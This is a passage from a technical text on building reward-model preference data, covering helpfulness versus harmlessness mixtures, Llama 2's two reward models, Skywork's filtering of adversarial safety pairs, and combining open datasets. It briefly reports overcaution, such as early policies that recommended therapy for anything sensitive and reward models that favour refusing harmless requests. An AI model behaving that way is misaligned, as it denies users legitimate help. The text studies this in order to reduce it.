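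Bai and colleagues built mixtures ranging from all helpfulness to all harmlessness data in steps of 10 percentage points, each with 42,000 comparisons. They trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Models trained on only one kind of data scored far below 50% accuracy on the other kind. A model that had learned nothing relevant would have scored about 50%, so these models were applying a learned preference where it was wrong, as in the refusal example.

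Reward models trained on a mix of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons did well on tests of both, and the exact ratio mattered less as the models grew. For large models, average accuracy rose steeply once the mixture contained some of each kind and then stayed nearly flat. For small models, it changed more gradually and had a clearer peak in the middle of the range. With the data fixed, larger models were also less sensitive to how much weight harmlessness pairs had in the loss. Raising that weight from 1 to 10 lowered helpfulness accuracy by 7.4% for the smallest model but by only 1.5% for the largest.

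Bai and colleagues suggest that larger models tolerate a wider range of mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons because they are better at separating harmful requests from reasonable ones. Another of their experiments fits this explanation. They measured how far a new prompt's internal representation lay from those of the helpfulness prompts. In the largest model, a random red-team prompt lay farther away than a random helpfulness prompt about 85% of the time, even though the method used no harmful examples. With ten such examples, the figure was 94%. Larger models generally separated the two kinds of prompts better.

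That doesn't prove that the models detected harm. Workers wrote the two sets of prompts under different instructions, so topic or style may also have distinguished them. Bai and colleagues suggest that a reward model may first classify a prompt by which dataset it resembles, then score the response on that basis. Such a model might treat a novelist's question about poisons as an attack, and testing on held-out pairs from the same two datasets would not reveal the problem.

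Mixing tasks does not always cause this conflict. When the team added summary comparisons to the helpfulness and harmlessness data, large reward models did as well on each type of comparison as models trained on that type alone. Judging summaries adds a skill, but it doesn't require the model to reverse its preference for the same type of response.

### What the red-team labels left out

A good ratio of harmlessness to helpfulness comparisons doesn't make up for missing kinds of comparisons. Because each conversation continued from the response the worker chose, Anthropic's helpfulness conversations tended to improve and its red-team conversations tended to get worse. The red-team data therefore contained few thoughtful answers to harmful requests after the first turn. A reward model trained on that data learned mostly what to penalize, and a response such as "I can't answer that" contains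 almost none of it.

During reinforcement learning, early policies gave the same exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. Their scores on red-team prompts had already reached the upper end of the scores in the harmlessness data, while their scores on helpfulness prompts could still rise. Bai and colleagues partly solved the problem by increasing the share of helpfulness prompts. A developer therefore sets the balance twice, once in the reward model's training pairs and again in the prompts used to train the policy.

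More red-team pairs of the same kind would probably not have helped, since a plain refusal already scored near the top. The team wanted pairs that included something better than a plain refusal, such as a response that explains why a request is harmful and tries to talk the user out of it. It recommended asking workers to choose the best response instead of the worst. In early trials, however, some workers got confused and made labelling errors when they had to provoke harmful behaviour and also pick the least harmful response. Having one group write the prompts and another label the responses might avoid this.

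Anthropic's next approach, *Constitutional AI* (2022), used an AI judge to label the harmlessness comparisons. This removes the conflicting instructions given to workers, but the comparisons must still include pairs that contrast a good refusal with a bad one.

### Llama 2's two reward models

Meta dealt with the conflict by training two reward models. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the company collected over 1.4 million comparisons for its chat models, with separate instructions for helpfulness and safety. It trained one reward model for each goal on the following data:

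- Helpfulness model: all of Meta's helpfulness data, plus equal parts sampled from Meta's safety data and from public datasets.
- Safety model: all of Meta's safety data and Anthropic's harmlessness data, plus enough helpfulness data from Meta and public datasets to make up 10% of the mixture.

The table shows how accurately each model ranked held-out pairs. "Clear preferences" are the pairs that annotators marked as "significantly better".

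| Test pairs | Safety model | Helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|
| Meta safety | 64.5% | 62.8% |
| Meta safety, clear preferences | 94.3% | 89.9% |
| Anthropic harmlessness | 74.7% | 71.0% |
| Meta helpfulness | 56.2% | 63.2% |
| Meta helpfulness, clear preferences | 64.6% | 80.7% |
| Anthropic helpfulness | 55.4% | 72.0% |

The helpfulness and safety models each score at least 50% on the other's tests, probably because each was trained on some of the other's data. The helpfulness model trails by only 2 to 4 points on the safety tests, while the safety model trails by 7 to 17 points on the helpfulness tests. Among clear preferences, the gaps are 4 points on safety and 16 on helpfulness.

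*Llama 2* attributes the specialization to the tension between helpfulness and safety, which it says may confuse a single reward model. The table only weakly supports using two models, because the safety model's mixture contained little helpfulness data and the helpfulness model handled safety nearly as well. A fair test would compare them with a single model of the same size trained on all the data in a well-chosen ratio. With two models, a developer also has to decide which score should count for a given prompt, which requires a way to tell harmful requests from ordinary ones outside the reward models.

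*Llama 2* reports that adding 10% helpfulness data to the safety model's training data particularly improved accuracy on pairs in which both responses were safe. Annotators had marked both responses as safe in 47% of the safety pairs and both as unsafe in 35%. The preferred response was safe and the other unsafe in only 18%. Meta left out pairs in which an annotator preferred an unsafe response to a safe one.

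Annotators often can't rank two safe responses on safety alone, so they may prefer the one that answers more of the question or declines more politely. Helpfulness data gives the reward model more examples of such differences. Even a reward model meant only for safety therefore needs comparisons that have little to do with harm, or it will choose poorly among responses from a policy that is already mostly safe.

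Another option is to label each pair for both helpfulness and harmlessness, as in part of the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. A developer can then find the pairs where the two labels conflict and decide which standard should take priority, instead of letting the proportions of two separate datasets determine the outcome.

### Safety data in the forty-dataset comparison

Newer models and benchmarks show that training a reward model only on harmlessness data makes it worse, while including some of that data helps. Liu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each dataset in their comparison, and four of those datasets are particularly relevant here. HH-RLHF Harmless contains Anthropic's harmlessness and red-team comparisons, and WildGuardMix is a safety dataset with both harmful and harmless prompts. The other two are mixtures from the RLHFlow project, one labelled as including safety data and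 one as excluding it.

| Benchmark | HH-RLHF Harmless | WildGuardMix | RLHFlow without safety | RLHFlow with safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 51.3 | 80.2 | 79.2 | 84.9 |
| RewardBench 2 | 31.3 | 55.1 | 61.4 | 64.4 |
| PPE, user votes | 41.9 | 54.9 | 65.8 | 66.2 |
| PPE, correctness | 49.2 | 60.1 | 63.4 | 62.6 |
| RMB | 36.1 | 61.6 | 63.4 | 66.8 |
| RM-Bench | 56.3 | 70.4 | 64.4 | 73.5 |
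| JudgeBench | 47.4 | 58.5 | 65.7 | 63.6 |
| Average | 44.8 | 63.0 | 66.2 | 68.9 |

The harmlessness dataset ranks last of the forty, with an average close to chance. However, its reward model agreed with only 41.9% of the user votes in a test of 16,000 pairs, where guessing would almost always score within about a point of 50%. The model had therefore learned something that runs against ordinary users' preferences.

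It is unclear what the reward model learned. It may have learned to prefer refusals, which would fit Anthropic's early results, but ordinary chat comparisons may contain too few refusals for this to explain the whole effect. Response length is another possible explanation. *Llama 2* reports that responses average 46 tokens in Anthropic's harmlessness data and 88 in its helpfulness data. If short refusals often beat longer harmful answers, a reward model could learn to prefer short responses in general, which would make it worse at predicting user votes.

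Labels reversed by mistake during data preparation could also produce poor scores. The red-team workers picked the more harmful response, so treating their choice as the preferred one would train a reward model to favour harm. Nothing in the results shows that this happened. Separate accuracies for harmful and harmless requests would help distinguish reversed labels from a bias towards refusals, but the comparison gives only one total per benchmark.

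Not all safety data produces such a result. WildGuardMix averages 18 points higher than the harmlessness dataset and beats it on every benchmark. It includes harmless prompts, so a builder can form pairs that favor compliance as well as pairs that favor refusal. It also has newer responses and different labels, so the harmless prompts may explain only part of the gap. It still scores only 54.9 on user votes, which suggests that learning when to refuse teaches a reward model little about what else people like in an answer.

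The two RLHFlow mixtures come closer to isolating the effect of adding safety data. The version with safety data scores 2.7 points higher on average. As one would expect, the gain comes from the four benchmarks with a safety or harmlessness part (both RewardBenches, RMB and RM-Bench), where its average is 5.3 points higher. Its average on the other three scores is 0.8 points lower. RewardBench's overall score is an average of four categories, so a rise of about 23 points in safety alone would account for the 5.7-point gain on that benchmark.

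This pattern suggests that the safety data improved judgments about safety with little loss elsewhere. It doesn't show that safety data improves reward models in general, although the overall averages might give that impression. We know the two mixtures only by name, so they may differ in other ways too, and the small loss on the benchmarks without a safety part could be due to chance.

### How Skywork filtered adversarial pairs

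Liu and colleagues saw the drawbacks of safety data more directly while building the first Skywork collection. They turned WildGuardMix, which labels prompts as harmful or benign and responses as refusals or compliance, into preference pairs. They marked the refusal as the chosen response for harmful prompts and the compliant answer for benign ones. Many prompts had several responses of both kinds, so this produced plenty of pairs, which the team then filtered in two stages.

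The team first tested an early reward model, trained on the other datasets in the collection, on the plain requests in WildGuardMix. It already ranked most of these pairs correctly, so the team dropped the plain pairs and kept only the *adversarial* ones, which rework harmful and benign requests into more challenging scenarios.

The team then trained a reward model on the adversarial pairs and the other datasets. On an internal validation set, general accuracy fell by more than safety accuracy rose. The team therefore kept only the adversarial pairs that the previous reward model had already ranked correctly. Safety still improved, and general accuracy hardly changed. The final collection includes 6,709 WildGuardMix pairs, about 8% of the total.

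It seems odd to discard the pairs a model gets wrong, since the model should learn the most from them. OffsetBias instead discarded pairs that its judges found easy. But pairs that a model already ranks correctly can still be useful if it scores the chosen response only slightly higher.

The refusal example suggests why the difficult pairs might have done harm. If a model can't tell a disguised harmful request from a harmless one that looks suspicious, it can't learn a separate rule for each. Training can then fit more labels only by raising or lowering the score of refusals on both, and that shift may spread to ordinary prompts. Pairs that the model ranks correctly strengthen a distinction it can already make. Some of the discarded pairs may also have been mislabeled.

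A simpler explanation is that the filter reduced the number of adversarial pairs, and a random sample of the same size might also have been less harmful than the full set. Liu and colleagues report no such control, and they describe the changes in accuracy without giving figures. Anthropic's results on model size also suggest that a larger reward model might interpret the difficult prompts correctly and benefit from them. The filter is a sensible fallback when a reward model has started to lose general accuracy, but there is little reason to apply it by default.

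Liu and colleagues saw a related problem with opposing preferences in general while working on their second series. In early experiments, reward models trained on mixtures of such pairs tended to rely on irrelevant features such as text format. Describing the relevant preference for each pair helped the team avoid combining conflicting pairs. They call these findings under-studied and give no measurements, so the findings are a reason to check for conflicts, but the remedy is untested.

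### Counting both kinds of error

A single safety score can hide whether a reward model tends to favor helping with harmful requests or refusing harmless ones. A model that always prefers refusal scores 100% on harmful requests and 0% on harmless ones, while one that always prefers compliance gets the reverse. Both average 50%. An average of 75% could mean 75% on each type of request, or 100% on harmful requests and 50% on harmless ones. Builders need both scores, preferably with harmless prompts that sound dangerous, because reward models are most likely to get those wrong.

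In Peng and colleagues' experiment on users' follow-up messages, correcting a few hundred labels on refusals made the reward model much more accurate on harmful requests but much less accurate on harmless ones. A combined score would have shown a sizable improvement and hidden the loss on harmless requests. The experiment also shows that recent models can still be sensitive to the balance of comparisons if refusals are rare in the training data. Anthropic's larger models performed well across a wide range of mixtures, but those mixtures contained thousands of comparisons of each kind at every ratio except the two extremes.

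Better data can improve a reward model's results on helpfulness and harmlessness at once. Liu and colleagues report the two separately on RMB's best-of-N lists. The two 8-billion-parameter reward models in the table are both built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

| Reward model | Helpfulness lists | Harmlessness lists |
|---|---|---|
| First Skywork series, about 80,000 pairs | 60.5% | 56.8% |
| Second Skywork series, 26 million pairs | 82.3% | 82.8% |

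The second series gained 22 points on helpfulness and 26 on harmlessness, so the first model evidently had room to improve on both before reaching any unavoidable trade-off. The amount, sources and curation of the data all changed between the two, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the share of safety pairs. RMB's helpfulness lists also don't specifically test needless refusals, so a reward model could do well on them and still score refusing a harmless request that sounds dangerous above answering it.

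## Combining open preference datasets

Few developers can afford to collect every kind of comparison a reward model needs, so many combine published datasets. Preference 700K, for example, combines eight. According to Liu and colleagues, language models wrote about 90% of its responses, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 supplied more than half of its labels. For the second Skywork collection, Liu and colleagues first tried to keep only the public prompts and sample new responses to them, but they couldn't afford to do this at scale.

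### Turning published datasets into one set of pairs

Some published datasets contain labelled pairs, while others contain ratings or rankings. Ratings from different datasets are hard to combine, because a 4 on an annotator's five-point scale has no obvious counterpart on a reward model's scale. A preference for one response over another means roughly the same thing in every dataset, so builders convert everything to pairs. The Skywork team, for example, kept the 7,221 of HelpSteer2's roughly 10,000 rated pairs in which one response was rated more helpful than the other.

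Converting rankings into pairs can unintentionally change a dataset's influence. A prompt with $k$ ranked responses yields up to $k(k-1)/2$ pairs. With four responses each, 10,000 prompts yield 60,000 pairs if the builder uses every combination, but only 10,000 with one pair per prompt. The six pairs from one prompt also provide less information than six independent pairs, because each response appears in three of them, so one misjudged response can produce three wrong labels.

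The next step is to remove duplicates, so that a pair that appears in three datasets isn't counted three times. Duplicates are common because the same data circulates under several names. UltraFeedback is part of Preference 700K, and *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) found that UltraFeedback also overlaps substantially with the Tulu preference data.

For the second Skywork collection, the team treated two entries as duplicates if they had the same conversation, chosen response and rejected response. This rule misses copies with opposite labels, where the chosen and rejected responses are swapped. A dataset builder can find these by ignoring response order when comparing entries, and then either keep one label or discard the pair.

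Anyone combining datasets also has to remove prompts that appear in the benchmarks. The Skywork team ran its usual search for shared runs of 13 words, then searched both prompts and responses for runs as short as five words. It used a language model to filter out common phrases and found no further contamination.

### How much weight each dataset gets

HelpSteer2 has about 7,000 pairs, and the four Magpie datasets in Skywork's first pool have about 343,000 in total. If a builder combined only these datasets and trained on every pair once, HelpSteer2 would supply about 2% of the training data. Liu and colleagues worried about this kind of *dilution*, in which a huge dataset leaves the others with little influence.

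A builder can change the proportions by sampling from dataset $i$ with probability proportional to $n_i^{\alpha}$, where $n_i is the number of pairs in the dataset. This probability is proportional to the dataset's size when $\alpha = 1$, proportional to the square root of its size when $\alpha = 1/2$, and the same for every dataset when $\alpha = 0$. The table shows the results for 350,000 draws.

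| Sampling rule | Small dataset's share | Average uses of each small-dataset pair | Average uses of each large-dataset pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to size | 2% | 1 | 1 |
| Square root of size | 12.5% | 6.25 | 0.89 |
| Equal | 50% | 25 | 0.51 |

Equal sampling repeats each pair in the small dataset 49 times as often as each pair in the large one. A reward model may then memorize the small dataset instead of learning anything general. A little repetition seems harmless. Malik and colleagues tried one, two and three passes through their data, and eight of their eighteen best reward models used two. However, these results are weak evidence about the effect of 25 passes.

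Heavy repetition is also a poor use of the large dataset, even if the small one has much better labels. Suppose the small dataset's labels are perfect, 30% of the large one's are wrong at random, and both test the same preferences. As before, let $s = 1-2e$ be the strength of the signal at error rate $e$. If each pair in dataset $i$ has weight $w_i$, the mixture is worth

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i n_i s_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2 n_i}$$

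clean pairs. That comes to 59,000 clean pairs with proportional sampling, 51,000 with the square root rule and only 13,000 with equal sampling. The best weights are proportional to $s$, so each pair in the small dataset should count 2.5 times as much as one in the large dataset. This gives the small dataset 5% of the training and makes the mixture worth 62,000 clean pairs.

Better labels alone therefore justify only a modest increase in the small dataset's weight. The argument for a larger increase is that the reward model learns something from the small dataset that it doesn't learn from the large one, such as how to recognize a fluent answer to the wrong question.

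Another option is to shrink the large dataset. When the Skywork team discarded most of the Magpie pairs, HelpSteer2's share rose from 2% to 9% without any repetition.

### Skywork and Tulu data, separately and together

Malik and colleagues ran the clearest test of combining two datasets. Their evidence is direct because they trained explicit reward models. The Tulu preference data contains about 270,000 pairs labeled by GPT-4o, and the Skywork data contains about 80,000 selected pairs. They trained reward models on each dataset alone and on both together, starting from five language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table shows RewardBench 2 scores averaged over the five language models.

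| Category | Tulu data | Skywork data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 72.8 | 61.9 | 74.8 |
| Precise instructions | 36.1 | 37.1 | 41.3 |
| Mathematics | 63.2 | 63.0 | 63.1 |
| Safety | 81.9 | 88.7 | 86.3 |
| Focus | 73.7 | 89.0 | 86.3 |
| Ties | 57.6 | 59.9 | 70.3 |
| Average | 64.2 | 66.6 | 70.3 |

For all five language models, combining the Skywork and Tulu data gave a higher average score than either dataset alone, by 1.5 to 8.8 points over the better one. With a 70-billion-parameter Tulu model, adding the Skywork data to the Tulu data raised the average from 66.2 to 72.2.

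Combining the datasets only mildly diluted the benefits of the Skywork data. Skywork pairs make up less than a quarter of the combination, but training on it preserves about four fifths of their advantage over the Tulu data on focus and two thirds on safety. The focus advantage probably comes largely from OffsetBias, part of the Skywork data, because its off-topic answers were made in much the same way as those in the benchmark. The safety advantage probably comes from WildGuardMix.

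The large gain on ties calls for some caution because the category has only 102 questions. Each question, such as one asking for a colour of the rainbow, has several right answers. A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, without large gaps between the right answers. Much of the gain comes from the Qwen-based reward model, which scored 62.4 and 56.0 with each dataset alone and 87.6 with both. Without this category, the combination's average lead over the Skywork data shrinks from 3.8 to 2.4 points, but the combination still comes first for all five language models.

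Some of the remaining gain may come from having more pairs, since the team found that using only part of either dataset lowered scores. Quantity can't explain everything, because the Skywork data alone beat the much larger Tulu data with all five language models. Testing a mix of the two datasets cut to 80,000 pairs would have separated the effect of quantity from the effect of mixing. Each score also comes from the best run with a given dataset and language model, across various training settings and random seeds. If the team tried more settings with the combined data, its best score would tend to be higher.

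A higher benchmark average also doesn't guarantee a better policy after PPO. Malik and colleagues found that reward models of differing accuracy produced similar policies, and they note that *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison et al., 2024) reported the same result.

### All open datasets together

Liu and colleagues trained one reward model on all forty datasets in their comparison. It averaged 68.9 over the seven benchmark scores, while a model trained on the best single dataset averaged 69.4. They conclude that simply accumulating preference pairs doesn't improve reward models.

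The table shows the combined data and the leading datasets. The Allen Institute for AI published separate preference data for each size of its OLMo 2 and Tulu 3 language models.

| Training data | RewardBench | Average of the other six scores | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B mixture | 84.2 | 66.9 | 69.4 |
| OLMo 2 13B mixture | 81.9 | 66.8 | 69.0 |
| **All datasets combined** | 79.5 | 67.1 | 68.9 |
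| RLHFlow mixture with safety data | 84.9 | 66.2 | 68.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 85.0 | 66.1 | 68.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B mixture | 82.1 | 66.5 | 68.7 |
| Preference 700K (mixture) | 85.6 | 65.9 | 68.7 |
| Tulu 3 405B mixture | 83.1 | 66.3 | 68.7 |

Nine of the twelve "single" datasets that finished within 1.3 points of the top are themselves mixtures; the exceptions are UltraFeedback, COIG-P and HelpSteer3. The comparison is therefore mainly between a pool of all the datasets and smaller, more carefully assembled mixtures.

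The half-point deficit is also within the 0.6-point noise between similar samples, so it doesn't show that pooling did harm. The deficit comes entirely from RewardBench, where the combined data ranks 26th of 40. It ranks first on the average of the other six scores, although its lead is just as negligible.

With so many datasets scoring so close together, the best one's lead is probably partly luck, and a builder couldn't have known in advance which dataset it would be. The 39 separate datasets average about 64. Pooling them all would have gained a builder almost 5 points over picking one at random and come close to the best single dataset, but it would have required far more training.

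### How both results can hold

Malik and colleagues compared a mixture with its two parts, the Tulu and Skywork data. Reward models trained on the Tulu data did poorly on off-topic answers and those trained on the Skywork data did poorly on factual errors, so each dataset filled a gap in the other. Liu and colleagues compared their pool with the best of 39 datasets, which itself already combined several sources. Once a mixture covers most of what the benchmarks test, adding another dataset fills fewer gaps and can still introduce wrong or conflicting labels.

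The pool also contained some very poor data, including Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons. If Liu and colleagues simply combined the datasets, each influenced the model in proportion to its size, whatever its quality. The resulting model still scored far above those trained on the worst datasets alone, so reward models can tolerate a good deal of bad data in a large mixture.

A dataset's score on its own is a poor guide to what it would add to a mixture. OffsetBias, part of Skywork's first collection, averages 57.9 alone, the fifth-lowest of the forty results. Among the collection's other datasets, HelpSteer2 scores 63.6, WildGuardMix 63.0, and the Magpie datasets at most 67.0. The collection as a whole averaged about 70, though it may have used a different base model, and strong results on the two versions of RewardBench raised its average.

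Leaving one dataset out of the mixture and retraining would be more informative. The change in score shows how much the dataset helps or hurts that particular mixture. This takes one training run per dataset, so a builder with forty datasets might group similar ones and leave out one group at a time.

### When datasets conflict

Adding a dataset can make a reward model worse at something it learned from the others, which is called *negative interference*. In Malik and colleagues' test, adding the Tulu data to the Skywork data lowered the focus score for all five language models and the safety score for four of them. The losses were small, and could have come from either dilution of the Skywork data or conflict between the two datasets' preferences. More training should help with dilution but would not remove a conflict.

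In early experiments, Liu and colleagues found that mixing opposite preferences can also lead reward models to rely on text format. They call the finding under-studied and don't explain it, but the Bradley-Terry loss may explain it.

Suppose two datasets of equal size each compare concise answers with detailed ones. Labellers chose the concise answer 80% of the time in one dataset and 20% in the other. Across the mixture they chose it half the time, so conciseness adds nothing to the reward model's score. Suppose also that in both datasets, when only one answer contained a list, labellers chose it 60% of the time. A list then adds $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$ to the score. The labellers cared much more about length than about lists, but the model learns only their weak preference for lists because the two groups disagreed about length.

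Sampling weights can settle such a conflict by accident. If the first dataset supplies three quarters of the training data, the concise answer wins 65% of the comparisons and the reward model learns to prefer it, even though nobody decided that concise answers are better.

A flexible reward model could instead learn both preferences by recognizing which dataset a prompt resembles, as Anthropic's may have done. But its preference on a new prompt could then depend on a superficial resemblance to one of the datasets.

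Developers can check for conflicts before mixing datasets by training a small reward model on each one and testing it on held-out pairs from the others. Accuracy near 50% suggests that training on one dataset does little to help predict the preferences in the other, while accuracy well below 50% suggests that the two contain opposite preferences. Reward models trained on only Anthropic's helpfulness data or only its harmlessness data would score low on the other set, even though large reward models learned both well from a mixture. A low score is therefore a reason to inspect the pairs, but the datasets may still be compatible if the prompts make clear which standard applies.

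In the second Skywork collection, the language models that described each pair rated 74% of the pairs as having low controversiality, 20% as medium and 6% as high. People agreed with 91% of these ratings in a sample. According to the team, conflicts are concentrated in the more subjective and controversial quarter of the data, so a builder with little time could look for conflicts there first.

### One selection rule for five datasets

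Djuhera and colleagues annotated several datasets in the same way and used the annotations to select individual pairs. They started with UltraFeedback, HelpSteer, Code-Preference-Pairs, the Tulu preference data and the general-purpose mixture ORPO. Llama 3.3 70B Instruct rated each prompt's quality and difficulty and assigned it to one of 12 task categories. FsfairX, an open reward model, scored both responses in each pair.

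In four of the datasets, FsfairX preferred the chosen response in only 70% to 80% of pairs. Code-Preference-Pairs did better, probably because broken code is easier to recognize. Djuhera and colleagues conclude that wrongly ordered pairs are common. Some of the disagreement must come from FsfairX's own mistakes, however, since it matches only 63% of user votes in PPE. It is also less independent than they suggest, because its training data, Preference 700K, includes UltraFeedback and HelpSteer. (They report similar results with another reward model.)

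They built a new mixture, *UltraMix*, in five steps.

1. Keep a pair only if its prompt is of good or excellent quality and not very easy, and if FsfairX prefers the chosen response.
2. Drop the pairs in each dataset whose chosen response scores in the lowest quarter. For Code-Preference-Pairs, keep only the top fifth, so that code doesn't take up too much of the mixture.
3. Remove duplicates, which leaves 170,000 pairs.
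4. Add 17,000 mathematics and code pairs on which FsfairX agrees with the label.
5. Add 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs that have prompts of only average quality but high-scoring chosen responses.

They added the last two steps because the 170,000-pair version did worse than the Tulu data on code and instruction following. The filters had apparently removed too many useful examples of some tasks.

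The results measure the quality of policies after DPO, so they are indirect evidence about reward models. The table shows average scores over 14 tests for two models previously fine-tuned on Tulu's example answers.

| Preference pairs | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| HelpSteer | 50.4 | 57.0 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 58.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 58.4 |
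| ORPO | 52.1 | 58.5 |
| Tulu preference data | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| UltraMix, 170,000 pairs | 54.2 | 60.5 |
| UltraMix, 187,000 pairs | 55.4 | 61.6 |
| UltraMix, 190,000 pairs | 56.0 | 62.1 |

The final version is 30% smaller than the Tulu data, and two models scored 2.1 and 2.5 points higher when trained on it. Djuhera and colleagues adjusted their recipe after seeing these models' results on the same tests, which may have inflated the lead. Six other models showed a smaller but consistent lead of 1.1 to 1.9 points.

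It is less clear which steps produced the gain. Adding 17,000 mathematics and code pairs should have raised the combined share of those subjects from 42% to about 47%, but the published breakdown shows it falling to 37%. The last step reportedly raised the share of information-seeking prompts from 33% to 39%, which would take about 11,000 extra pairs, but it added only 3,000. Either the breakdown is wrong or the versions differ in ways missing from the recipe. The main results also include no policy trained on all five datasets without filtering, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from filtering and how much from combining the sources.

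The recipe may suit DPO better than reward modeling because, like the best setting in *AIR*, it favours high-scoring chosen responses and leaves few comparisons among mediocre ones. Removing every pair that contradicts FsfairX would also remove many pairs that could correct FsfairX's mistakes. A reward model trained on the rest might largely reproduce FsfairX's judgments. To test this, a builder could train reward models on UltraMix and on a random sample of the same size from the five datasets, then compare them on human-labelled pairs that FsfairX ranked wrongly.
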